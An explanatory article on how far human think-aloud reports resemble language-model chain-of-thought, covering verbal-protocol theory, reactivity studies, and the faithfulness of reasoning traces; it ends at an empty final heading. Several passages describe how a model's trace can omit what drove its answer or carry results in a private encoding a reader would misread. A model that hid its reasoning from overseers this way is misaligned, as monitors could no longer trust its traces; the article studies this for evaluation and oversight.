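# Limits of the analogy between human think-aloud and model chain-of-thought

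## What think-aloud reports and chain-of-thought are

Thinking aloud is a method of psychological research in which a person says their thoughts while working on a task, without stopping to interpret or explain them. What the person says is a think-aloud report. Psychologists have used these reports to study how people play chess, diagnose patients, read and do arithmetic. Chain-of-thought is the practice of having a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) write intermediate text before it gives an answer. The text from one run is called a reasoning trace. Written down, a think-aloud report can look much like a reasoning trace, since both may contain partial results, false starts and corrections.

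People read both think-aloud reports and chains of thought to find out how an answer was reached. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over when to believe such records, and they have developed a theory and some tests. It is natural to want to apply the theory and tests to models.

*What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, a paper on thinking aloud in cross-cultural research, traces the method back to Wilhelm Wundt, who had participants in his laboratory look inward and describe their mental processes in detail. Critics objected that observing one's own thinking interferes with it, so Wundt was collecting interpretations of thought rather than thought itself. Behaviourists rejected introspection altogether. Thinking aloud survived by giving participants a task to attend to instead of their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, take Adriaan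 de Groot's chess studies of the 1940s as a model of the method. In those studies, strong players looked at positions from unfamiliar games and thought aloud while choosing the best next move, so their attention was on the board.

### How a session runs

Running a think-aloud session well depends largely on keeping the experimenter from interfering. Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994), in *The Think Aloud Method*, a handbook from the University of Amsterdam, recommend a quiet room, a glass of water and a very short instruction to do the task and say out loud what comes to mind. They advise against "Tell me what you think" because people hear it as a request for an opinion. In the script from Vaniea's *Think Aloud Design Kit* (2024), written for a university course on usability, the researcher asks participants not to plan or explain what they say and to "act as if you were alone, speaking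 to yourself loudly". In *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, the experimenters told participants that talking aloud meant no extra thinking, no different thinking and no filtering.

Participants then practise thinking aloud, to break the lifelong habit of explaining themselves to whoever is listening. Vaniea's participants multiply 120 by 8. Van Someren and colleagues suggest a puzzle in which a bottle of wine costs £5, the wine costs £4.50 more than the bottle, and the participant has to work out the price of the bottle (25 pence). If participants start to analyse their own problem-solving, the experimenter corrects them and they practise more. Most people talk quite automatically after a few minutes to 15 minutes, and the handbook's advice is to give up on those who still find it hard after that.

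During the task, the experimenter says only "Keep on talking", and only when the participant falls silent. Experimenters who know the subject matter find this difficult because they want to help. The choice of task also affects how much participants say. They have little to report if they can solve the problem automatically, and they tend to stop talking if it overloads their memory.

Van Someren and colleagues estimate that typing out the recording afterwards takes about ten times as long as the session did. The typist keeps the stammers and half-finished words, marks pauses with dots, and avoids question marks, because hearing a question in someone's tone is already an interpretation. Researchers then cut the transcript into segments, mostly at the pauses, and give each segment a code from a scheme they derived from a model of how people might do the task.

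In one of the handbook's examples, Ronald Hamel had architects design a play facility for children. One architect wonders aloud about a water tap, decides that a tub would be more fun, worries that it will make a mess in winter, and settles on water that someone can turn off when it gets cold. Hamel coded fragments like these as analysing a problem, proposing a solution, implementing it or evaluating it, and found that the four steps recurred in cycles. Many architects believe instead that they work by an unstructured flow of ideas, which is a good reason to record people at work rather than ask them afterwards how they work.

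### What people can report

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon supplied the theory behind think-aloud reports. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they treat spoken words as data that a theory of thinking has to account for, like reaction times or eye movements, rather than as a direct view of the mind. They point out that weighing things requires at least a rudimentary theory of the pan balance, and that recording speech likewise requires a theory of how people come to produce it.

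Ericsson and Simon's account distinguishes two stores of memory. Long-term memory is very large and slow to search. Short-term memory holds only the few items the person is currently attending to (Ericsson and Simon put the number at four, with a question mark). A person thinking aloud voices some of what is in short-term memory at that moment and cannot report anything that never enters it.

Mental arithmetic shows which parts of thinking people can report. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly from long-term memory, with no intermediate step to mention. An adult who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to hold a series of intermediate items, such as the 3 to carry and the partial product 315, and might say any of these aloud. Nobody can report how they retrieved the product of 5 and 7, how they recognise a face, or how they carry out a skill that long practice has made automatic.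 Ericsson and Simon compare such a skill to a compiled computer program, which runs much faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available. A novice can therefore sometimes report steps that an expert cannot.

The theory explains why reports have gaps. The person may never have attended to a step, or may have attended to it without mentioning it, which happens most when the task is hard. Reports given after the task also leave out steps the person has forgotten.

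What a person has to do in order to speak also matters, and here Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization.

At Level 1, the person says aloud thoughts that are already in words or in a form just as easy to say, such as the numbers in a sum. Ericsson and Simon predict that this neither changes nor slows the thinking.

At Level 2, the person has to put into words something they are attending to in another form, such as the position of a tile in a puzzle or an item on a web page that has caught their eye. This takes time, and Ericsson and Simon expect slower work and a less complete report, but the same sequence of thoughts.

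Level 3 covers everything that requires further processing before the person can speak. Explaining one's reasons is the standard case. Describing movements that one normally makes without attending to them belongs here too, and so does reporting only a selected kind of thought, as when drivers call out every hazard they notice and nothing else. Now the person may have to attend to things that the task alone would never have brought up, and Ericsson and Simon expect the thinking itself to change. (If the person would have attended to the requested information anyway, they expect little effect.)

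Ericsson and Simon set out the evidence at length in *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). A later meta-analysis largely supports their distinction between thinking aloud and explaining.

Ericsson and Simon illustrated the distinction with a three-panel figure in their 1998 paper. They were responding to a colleague, Smagorinsky, who held that turning thought into speech raises it to a new level of articulation and therefore alters it. The top panel shows silent thinking as a sequence of fairly stable thoughts with periods of processing between them. In the middle panel, the person thinks aloud, and words accompany the same sequence. In the bottom panel, the person describes and explains. The sequence has changed and includes additional thoughts, and the person produces some of the material only so that a listener can follow. Ericsson and Simon agreed with Smagorinsky about the bottom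 panel but not the middle one, where they argued that speech is a by-product and the thoughts would have come in the same order without it.

### Two ways a report can go wrong

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, distinguish two faults in verbal reports. One is reactivity, a change in the process or its result caused by the request to verbalize. Researchers usually test for it by comparing accuracy and time with a silent control, in which people do the same task without talking. If talking only slows people down, few theories are affected. If it changes how many answers they get right, the researcher has been studying a different process from the one intended. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that this test can miss reactivity, because talking could alter the process without changing accuracy or time.

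A think-aloud report has veridicality if it neither omits thoughts that occurred nor adds thoughts that did not. Additions are usually worse than omissions, because the analyst cannot tell an invented thought from a real one. Veridicality is much harder to test. Researchers need a second, simultaneous record of the same process, such as the participant's eye movements, and for most tasks no such record is nearly as detailed as speech. A silent control group does not help, because its members produce no report to compare.

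Someone might think aloud without changing their thinking at all and still leave most of it out of the report. Ericsson and Simon argue that think-aloud reports are largely non-reactive, meaning that talking doesn't change the thinking, but they describe the reports as often quite incomplete. Russo and colleagues are less confident about reactivity, and want researchers to run a silent control instead of using theory to predict which tasks are unaffected.

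How a researcher elicits a report affects how strong it is as evidence. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a problem by way of an intermediate goal X. If the researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and the person says yes, Ericsson and Simon count this as weak evidence, since the person could easily give that answer without consulting any memory of the solution. The evidence is much stronger if the person says, unprompted and while working, that they are trying to get X, and stronger still if X is relevant to the problem and fits the rest of what they did.

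### How a language model comes to write its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, the computer runs the text so far through the model's fixed stack of layers once, in order. This forward pass gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts another pass on the longer text. An answer of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred passes.

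The stack has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a fixed number of steps in succession. A calculation that needs more steps has to spread over several passes, and some of its results must then go through the written tokens. The model has no private notebook besides. (In practice the program stores some internal results from earlier passes to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text.)

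In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out. Large models then wrote out steps of their own and got many more arithmetic word problems right. Other researchers soon found that simply asking a model to think step by step often had a similar effect. Since 2024 developers have built reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before answering without being asked to. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning. They give the model problems with answers that a program can check, let it write many traces, and adjust it so that the kinds of traces that ended in correct answers become more likely.

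In its basic form, this procedure rewards the answer but does not reward the trace for being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace states what actually produced the model's answer. It is the nearest counterpart to veridicality, but veridicality compares a report with the thoughts a person had, while faithfulness does not assume that a model has thoughts. It assumes only that something in the model's input and computation made it give one answer and not another.

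### Why evaluators want the analogy to hold

A test score shows how many answers were right, but not how the test taker reached them. A pupil might get through a reading test by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Test developers therefore collect response-process evidence, meaning evidence that test takers reach their answers by the process the test is meant to measure. Think-aloud reports are a standard source of it. *Beyond retrofitting*, a validation study of a diagnostic reading test, had each student think aloud over three of six passages, in Chinese or English, after practising on an anagram and a short text. The researchers coded the transcripts with a scheme of 15 reading subskills. A second coder independently coded four of the reports and agreed with the first on 81.4% of the codes.

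Think-aloud studies are slow work even with a handful of students. A reasoning model produces a written trace in complete sentences with every answer, so researchers don't have to recruit participants, remind them to keep talking, or transcribe what they say. An evaluator can apparently read the trace to find out whether a model solved a physics problem by applying physics or by recalling a similar problem. Some researchers have begun to use such traces in validating tests.

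They assume by analogy that a model's reasoning trace, like a person's think-aloud report, records at least some of the steps that led to the answer. This is an empirical claim that could be false, and the similarity between the two kinds of text does little to settle whether it is true. Models learn to write from text people have written, and much of the reasoning in that text consists of worked solutions and explanations for readers. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, this is Level 3 material, the kind they trust least as a record of spontaneous thinking. A model could learn to write fluently in this style whether or not the steps it writes determine its answer.

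The first question when comparing a person with a model is whether the process would have run the same way without the words. Ericsson and Simon say that it would for a person thinking aloud. The same cannot be true of a model in the same sense, because each token it writes becomes input to later passes. That input can still matter a great deal or hardly at all, so a model might need every line of its trace or might have given the same answer without it.

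A think-aloud report or a chain-of-thought may not include what determined the answer. A person can leave out a step because they never attended to it. A model's trace can leave out anything that happened inside the forward passes, and it can also include steps that had no effect on the result.

Researchers can check a person's think-aloud report against a silent control condition, eye movements and an analysis of what the task requires. They can do much more with a model whose workings are open to them. They can run it on the same problem a thousand times, with and without a trace, change a line halfway through the trace and let the model continue from there, or examine the network's internal activations before it writes anything.

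## One multiplication, spoken by a person and written by a model

Ericsson and Simon suggest 24 × 36 as a warm-up before thinking aloud. Someone working it out in their head might say "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". Nobody could follow this as an explanation, nor should they be able to, because the speaker is busy with the calculation and is not addressing anyone.

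To multiply 36 by 24, the person splits 24 into 4 and 20. Four sixes are 24, so they keep the 4 and carry the 2. Four threes are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, so 4 × 36 is 144. "Let's see" presumably fills the time while they remember the next step. Then 20 × 36 is 720, and 144 + 720 is 864.

A lot of this is missing from the fragments. The person never says that four sixes are 24 or that four threes are 12, because they retrieve those facts whole. The final addition is missing too. And there is a more awkward gap, because the person might have split 36 instead, into 6 and 30:

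| Fragment | If the person splits 24 | If the person splits 36 |
|---|---|---|
| "carry the 2" | 4 × 6 = 24 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| "fourteen" | 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 | 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 |
| "one forty four" | 4 × 36 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 144 |
| "seven twenty" | 20 × 36 = 720 | 30 × 24 = 720 |

Every fragment fits both calculations. This is a coincidence of the two numbers (with 24 × 37 the partial products would differ), but a useful one. The intermediate results are all correct and the person used all of them, yet they don't show which calculation the person did.

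A spoken intermediate result such as 144 can rule out some methods. Since 24 × 36 is (30 − 6)(30 + 6), someone who remembers their algebra can get 864 as 900 − 36 without computing 144. This is why Ericsson and Simon want a *task analysis* alongside the transcript, in which the researcher works out which methods a participant could have used, given what the participant knows.

### Leaving the words out

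Suppose the person does the same sum silently. On Ericsson and Simon's account almost nothing changes. They have to keep 144 in mind while they work out 720, whether or not they say it. (Arithmetic is not the safest ground for this claim. Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud altered accuracy in simple addition.)

Suppose a model writes "4 × 36 = 144, 20 × 36 = 720" and then the answer. The pass that produces the answer has both partial products in its input, so it only has to add them. If the model has to answer straight after the question, its layers must compute 864 from 24 and 36 without those products, which they may be able to do. Suppressing the text therefore makes the problem harder for the model. If Ericsson and Simon are right, this isn't true of a person who is kept silent, and the experimenter loses only the record of the person's thinking.

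Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this formally. They treat the model as a function *M* that takes a text and returns one token. Call the question $S_0$ and the text after *k* tokens $S_k$. Then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where ⊕ means adding to the end. (Models usually choose tokens partly at random. Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the input, so that the same input always gives the same token.) Treating each number as a single token, the multiplication goes:

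- $S_0$ = 24 × 36?
- $S_1$ = 24 × 36? 144
- $S_2$ = 24 × 36? 144 720
- $S_3$ = 24 × 36? 144 720 864

Each application of *M* can do only a limited amount of work, starting only from $S_k$. Levy and colleagues therefore call the written tokens *state*, the programmer's term for what a process must store to continue. They contrast state with a log, which records what a program has done and can be deleted without changing how the program runs. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, a think-aloud report is an incomplete log. A reasoning trace reads like a log too, but the model may be unable to finish without it.

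### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

The text can be necessary without being a good account of the work. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Someone is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, their memory resets to what it was when they walked in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, until they have written the solution.

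With 24 × 36 on the board, a sensible person would spend the first ten seconds working out 4 × 36 and write "144", without writing down 4 × 6 or the carried 2. In the next ten seconds, they see "144" and have to guess what it was for. They can probably do so because they know how they would approach the multiplication. They could also use abbreviations or a private code, and someone looking in through the window might misread everything on the board.

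The second example involves no mind at all, which makes it more useful. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and turn up in many counting problems. To get the next one, multiply the list so far by itself in reverse order and add up the products:

$$42 = 1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1$$

A simple program can read the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, compute the next number and append it, just as a model appends a token. The program needs all five numbers to compute 42, but it would be odd to call the list an explanation of how it got there, since none of the multiplications appears in it.

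More than one method could produce this list. Another rule computes each Catalan number from the previous one and its place in the list (to go from 14 to 42, multiply by 18/6). A program using that rule would print the same numbers but would not use 1, 1, 2 and 5 after reaching 14. So a reader cannot tell from the list which entries mattered for the answer.

Levy and colleagues then vary the program. One version computes two numbers at a time and writes down only the second, recomputing the others when it needs them. It writes 1, 5, 42. (They print the sequence as 1, 2, 5, apparently by mistake.) The answer is still right, but three of the five intermediate results are not written down.

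In the other version, the program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts ten from each number it reads, does the usual calculation, and adds ten to the result, then removes the ten from the final answer. A model working this way might write 154 and 730 for our multiplication and then answer 864. Its calculation would be correct, but a teacher would see two mistakes and a lucky guess.

The example shows that a text the model needs could mean something different to the model than to a reader. It is not evidence that models add ten to their partial products, and there is decent reason to doubt that they do, because they learn from text in which 144 means 144, and a private code would take extra work. Levy and colleagues also suggest that training on ordinary language may bias models towards storing their results in line with ordinary meaning, but they leave the question open.

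Elsewhere they are less cautious and state that the text is not a faithful explanation. They also think real encodings are probably far more intricate than adding ten. But the studies they cite found traces with omissions, or models that disregarded details of their own text, in particular settings. That supports the weaker claim that the text is not reliably faithful. Their more troubling example is a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach", which might serve some purpose in the computation other than prompting a reconsideration. A reader can at least check the arithmetic behind 144, but a remark about changing course offers no similar check, so researchers have to edit or replace the text to find out what it does.

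### What written steps add

The formula doesn't show how much the extra passes help. Theorists have studied this for idealised versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more in one pass than a circuit of logic gates with a fixed number of successive stages, however long the input. Some problems seem to need more successive stages as they grow. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, gives the example of graph connectivity, such as working out from a list of roads whether one can drive from town A to town B. The route may run through any number of other towns, and under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough to handle every map in one pass.

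Written tokens loosen this limit because each one starts another pass through the layers. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, worked out how the gain depends on the number of tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the tokens hardly help, and the model stays within the single-pass limit. But a transformer that can write about *T* tokens can compute whatever a circuit of *T* gates can.

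Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe a construction in which a model works through a diagram of a calculation. For the multiplication, the diagram has a point for each result (144, 720 and 864) and an arrow from each result to any other that depends on it. The model works out one point per token, so the three points take three tokens. For each point, the model's attention mechanism, the part of a layer that draws on other positions in the text, fetches the results that the point depends on. The rest of the layer combines them, and the outcome becomes the next token.

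A model could also run more rounds without writing anything. In what Xu and Sato call latent thought, the output of the last layer goes back in as a list of numbers instead of a word. Such a model can work out 144 and 720 at the same time, since neither depends on the other, so it needs only two rounds, though it also needs a larger network. A person could not read what passes between the rounds. Words do have an advantage in some approximate counting problems, but that is because the model chooses them at random, not because people can read them. The benefit therefore comes from the extra rounds and the stored results, and the theorems give no reason to expect those results to make sense as English.

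These results also don't settle anything about 24 × 36, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Nor does the theory put multiplication beyond a single pass, since circuits with a constant number of stages can multiply two numbers of any length if their gates can take a majority vote. However, Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, warns against inferring what a model has learned from what its architecture permits, or inferring the architecture's limits from the model's failures.

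Models do some multi-step work inside a single pass. Pan and colleagues describe experiments on questions that combine two facts, where early layers identify the person or thing linking the facts and later layers use it to find the answer. A large model may well get 24 × 36 in the same way, without writing anything first. If so, it didn't need the 144 and the 720 in its trace. It is much more likely to need written partial products for two twelve-digit numbers, though the two traces might look alike apart from their length.

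When people simply know the answer to a multiplication, they have no steps to report, which helps the researcher. A model that has learned to show its working may write out steps even for a product it could have answered at once.

### What "sole carrier" means

Levy and colleagues call the token sequence the "sole carrier of information between cycles", though later passes use more than the words.

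When a model processes the token "144", every layer computes a list of numbers for that position, based on all the text up to there. The key-value cache stores these internal states, and later passes read them. Suppose some layer has already worked out 720 at the position where the text has only "144". A later pass could use that 720, and a reader would see no sign of it. Something like this happens in small models. Pan and colleagues report that Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed a transformer trained to find paths through a tree, and found that it used certain token positions as working memory for separate parts of the search.

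Levy and colleagues reply that, for a given model, the tokens determine everything in the cache. That is correct, but a reader has only the text and cannot work out the cache's contents by reading it. Similarly, a seed determines all of a random number generator's output, but nobody can tell what the output will be by looking at the seed.

Boman distinguishes more carefully between the token history, which later passes depend on; the work state, which includes the cache; and the characters that appear on a screen. No later pass reads the characters, which render the tokens for people.

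The phrase "sole carrier" is accurate in one respect, the number of successive steps. A state from layer 10 at an earlier position can feed layer 11 and above at later positions, but not layers 1 to 10. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layers only as a token. Work at earlier positions therefore lets the model do more in parallel, but it cannot make the chain of successive steps longer than the stack of layers. Yu and colleagues, whose work Pan and colleagues also describe, had to add a mechanism for lower layers to reuse results from higher ones, and accuracy on multi-step questions rose substantially.

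If a calculation is short enough, the model can complete it within its stack of layers without writing any intermediate steps. The whiteboard analogy also slightly understates what the model retains. The person in the room gets back only the words, while the model also gets back what its layers computed at each word from the text up to that point.

### Speech may feed back too

The contrast may be unfair to people. Someone who says "one forty four" also hears it, and might continue the calculation from what they heard. Smagorinsky raises this kind of objection in *Thinking and Speech and Protocol Analysis*, the 1998 article that prompted Ericsson and Simon's three-panel figure. Smagorinsky works in the tradition of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who regarded language as a tool that people acquire from their culture and think with. If speech is such a tool, speaking during an experiment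 can change the thinking that the experimenter wants to record.

Ericsson and Simon answered that Smagorinsky had relied on their early publications and missed about 30 newer studies. According to them, many experiments since 1980 had tested the effects of different kinds of verbalizing, and none had found a change in the sequence of thoughts when participants received proper instructions. They also argued that Vygotsky supported their position, because he had distinguished inner speech, which "appears disconnected and incomplete", from speech meant for other people to understand. "Carry the 2" is plainly the disconnected kind. They argued that the transcripts in which Smagorinsky saw speech altering thought contained descriptions and explanations for a listener, and nobody disputes that explaining changes thought.

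Smagorinsky (2011), in *Vygotsky and Literacy Research*, objects that the evidence is indirect because researchers mostly compare results. In a 1959 experiment by Feldman, for example, one participant thought aloud while predicting the outcomes of a two-way choice, and two large groups made their predictions silently. Neither the kinds of choices nor the number of correct predictions differed. Smagorinsky adds that most of the studies Ericsson and Simon reviewed used thinking aloud to investigate something else and did not test the method itself. He acknowledges, however, that they have hundreds of studies to support them, and says the case for the Vygotskian view is still being developed.

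The evidence favors Ericsson and Simon, although "no difference in results" is a weaker claim than "no difference in thinking". The comparison with models depends little on who is right. Talking during arithmetic may well have an effect. *Talking while Computing in Groups* (Zahner and Moschkovich, 2010) studied computational private speech, which students produce while they calculate and which is useful to both the speaker and the group's discussion. But even if saying "one forty four" helps a person hold on to the number, the number was already in their memory, and a person who keeps quiet still has that memory. A model in the middle of a long calculation has nowhere besides its written text to keep a result that must go back to its first layer.

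### Pencil and paper

Written working seems a better human counterpart to a model's chain-of-thought than thinking aloud. Many adults can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, but few can do it in their heads. The partial products on the page are part of the calculation rather than a by-product, because the person reads them to add them up. If someone changed the partial product 144 to 154 while the person was looking away, the person would probably answer 874 instead of 864.

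The page also has gaps and private meanings of the kind that Levy and colleagues describe. Nobody writes down that four sixes are 24. A carried 2 is a small figure above a column. Many people write the second partial product as 72, shifted one place to the left, and understand it as 720. Anyone who learned the same method reads this without trouble, but someone who didn't would think that the person had added 72 to 144 incorrectly.

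Ericsson and Simon hold that talking does not change the course of thought, but they allow that writing can. They report that many scientists consider writing the most effective and most demanding way to develop their thinking, because they can criticise a thought once it is on the page. These scientists are describing drafting papers, which is quite different from doing long multiplication.

Wolff-Michael Roth gives a closer case in his foreword to Smagorinsky's book. A physics professor lecturing on cooling by magnetism is at the board, trying to repair an explanation that went wrong the time before. His hand moves to several places on the graph before he draws a line. He draws one thin line but then doesn't use its endpoint as expected. He gives up on this diagram and produces the correct one about 20 minutes later. Roth considers the marks and movements part of the professor's thinking,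 since each gives him something new to look at. This is one interpretation of one short recording, but the professor's struggle makes it hard to believe that he had the diagram in his head all along.

The comparison fails when it comes to memory. Levy and colleagues object to calling a reasoning trace a scratchpad because people use paper to *supplement* what they remember. The person knows why the 144 is there and which method they are halfway through, and if they smudge the figure they may still recall it. They can also cross things out or decide that a step isn't worth writing. At each pass, the model has to recover the figure, its purpose and the method from the tokens and the internal states that the tokens determine. Its position is closer to that of a person who takes over a stranger's half-finished multiplication and can continue because both of them learned the method at school.

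The model did not need its trace for the easy product, and people working on paper can also write steps they do not need. A pupil who sees at once that 24 × 36 is 864 may still write the partial products 144 and 720 above it, because the teacher gives marks for working.

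## Solving the same problems with and without verbalizing

In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that had compared people who verbalized with a silent control group. For people who only thought aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was −.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. All kinds of verbalizing tended to slow the work.

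This is the pattern Ericsson and Simon had predicted, although it should be said that Ericsson helped to do the pooling.

Teachers deliberately use explaining to help pupils learn. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues had pupils explain a text about blood circulation to themselves, sentence by sentence, and those pupils understood it better than others who read it twice. Because explaining improves understanding, it is a poor way to find out how someone reads when left alone.

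### Where talking changes the result

Russo and colleagues gave 24 students four tasks: solving anagrams, choosing between two gambles, adding three three-digit numbers in their heads, and completing Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that involves finding the missing figure in a 3 × 3 pattern. Over all four tasks together, accuracy did not differ significantly between thinking aloud and working silently, but opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the addition by 14. It had no reliable effect on the other two tasks.

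In one of the gambles, students had to choose whether a 32% chance of winning $6.90 or a 54% chance of winning $4.30 had the higher expected payoff. The second does, by $2.32 to $2.21, but multiplying this out is tedious and guessing is tempting. Russo and colleagues suspect that students guessed less when an experimenter was listening. Talking also lengthened the average time for a correct choice from 33.8 to 41.2 seconds, which is consistent with less guessing. For the addition, they suspect that talking interfered with remembering the partial sums. They call both explanations speculative.

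Ericsson and Simon's theory did not predict well which of these tasks verbalizing would affect. According to the theory, verbalizing should not affect the anagrams or gambles but might affect the other two tasks. Yet it changed the results on the gambles and not on Raven's matrices. But each comparison was between six students who talked and six who didn't, which is weak evidence against the theory even with 45 problems per student.

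The experiment also included students who worked silently but knew they would have to report their thoughts after each problem. Their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as that of the students who talked. People in a silent control group therefore must not expect questions about their thinking.

Thinking aloud can affect some people's scores on Raven's matrices. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of how self-reports affect performance, describe an experiment by Fox and Charness (2010) in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on the test. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness thought that talking might help older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this, and the cause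 remains unclear.

Even a much smaller request can change scores on this test. When Double and Birney asked students to rate their confidence after each item, their scores went up. In older adults, the ratings helped those who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who weren't.

Thinking aloud can also hurt performance on a task that looks easy to talk about. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013), 60 students interpreted line graphs of three variables, for example showing how maize yield depends on planting density and nitrogen. Each graph stayed in view, so there was little to remember. Students who studied each graph silently before interpreting it got more graphs right than students who thought aloud throughout.

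Ali and Peebles call this result definitive, which is too strong for groups of 15. There is also a problem with the scoring. The students who thought aloud were scored on what they said while still puzzling, whereas the silent students could discard a bad interpretation before they opened their mouths. (Another group thought aloud and then gave a summary, so they had a chance to correct themselves too. They still ranked well below the silent group, which counts against this objection.)

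A researcher can reasonably expect thinking aloud to be harmless on a new task, but would be unwise to skip the silent group.

### Trick questions for people and for models

If you overtake the person in second place in a race, what place are you in? The answer is second, but many people think of first. The question comes from a verbal *cognitive reflection test*, whose questions each suggest a particular wrong answer. Psychologists usually assume that people who answer correctly stopped to reflect and that people who give the tempting answer did not. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, checked this assumption by having people think aloud while taking the test.

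Two studies tested 201 people in all, but only the first, with 99 people, had a silent group. Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to the number of right answers or of tempting wrong ones. The comparison could have missed a modest effect, because with about 50 people in each group it would fail to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. Still, the result agrees with the pooled studies.

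Since thinking aloud had not visibly affected performance on the test, Byrd and colleagues could treat the recordings as evidence of how people normally take it. Most correct answers involved some reflection, while most of the tempting wrong answers were given without any. In the remaining 19% to 31% of responses, people either were right immediately or reconsidered and still got it wrong.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested early chatbots with and without written working on 150 new versions of the mathematical reflection test. In one of them, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out some working first and got 95% of the questions right. When told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining,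 it wrote no working and still got 88% right. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly.

An older GPT-3 model answered directly by default and got 5% right. Adding the suffix "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" made it write out its working every time and raised its score to 28%. The share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%, so the model mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for another. If thinking aloud had changed the answers of Byrd's participants this much, the recordings would not have shown how people normally take the test.

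ChatGPT-4's loss of seven points looks more like the human result, but it doesn't support the same conclusion. When people do equally well in silence, that suggests they go through the same steps either way. ChatGPT-4 could answer most of the questions without writing anything, but that doesn't show whether it used the algebra when the algebra was there.

A right answer from a silent model does not show anything like reflection either. Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3 two solved examples before each question of one type, and its accuracy rose from 2% to 92%. In one of these questions, seven people need seven hours to tailor seven jackets, and the model has to work out how long four people need for four jackets. It can get such questions right by repeating the number of hours.

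### Problems that talking spoils

Some problems, which psychologists call insight problems, seem to require a kind of thinking that people cannot put into words. In one example, a boy and his father are in a car accident, the father dies, and the doctor who sees the boy in the emergency room says "This child is my son!" People who assume the doctor is a man get stuck until they suddenly think of the mother, if they ever do, and they have no series of steps to report.

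Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, tested whether verbalizing interferes with solving such problems. In the first two of their four experiments, they interrupted students after two minutes and had them either write down how they had been trying to solve the problem or do a crossword. Students who wrote about their strategies solved 36% of the problems in the first experiment and 37% in the second, compared with 46% and 48% for those who did the crossword. A third group in the second experiment worked without interruption and solved 51%, so the crossword had not helped students by giving them a rest.

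Describing strategies when asked is not thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. Schooler and colleagues knew this, so in the other two experiments they used standard think-aloud instructions and prompted students who were silent for 15 seconds. Students who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems than silent students, but did just as well on logic puzzles of similar difficulty. In the last experiment, the gap was 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than 2 on logic puzzles.

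Schooler and colleagues think that talking directs attention to whatever is easy to say and away from the memory search that would bring up the missing idea. Durkin observed in 1937 that people often fall silent just before an insight, so an experimenter who prompts them to keep talking may interrupt them when the idea is about to come.

Schooler and colleagues also considered whether people who have announced an approach are simply embarrassed to drop it. To test this, they told some students about mental ruts and urged them to try something else when stuck. Thinking aloud still hurt performance on the insight problems. Unexpectedly, students who thought aloud now did 29 points worse on the logic puzzles too. The researchers suggest that the hint made them search their memories for a trick that didn't exist. If so, whether talking is harmful depends on how the person approaches the problem,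 and a researcher cannot predict it from the problem alone.

Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, responds to this line of research by arguing that the experimenters had prescribed what people should say. His example is research on *verbal overshadowing*, the finding that people who describe a face are then worse at recognizing it. Participants in those studies had to keep describing the face for five minutes, covering each feature in as much detail as possible. Nobody does this spontaneously, and Ericsson attributes the worse recognition to being required to do it.

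This is a good answer to the face studies and to Schooler's first two experiments, but it does not cover the other two, where students could say what they liked. Those two used only three insight problems, which Schooler and colleagues had chosen because talking had hurt performance on them the most in the earlier experiments. The 35-point gap therefore probably overstates the effect on insight problems in general, though there is probably some effect, since a gap appeared in two separate groups of students.

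### Six such tasks, given to models

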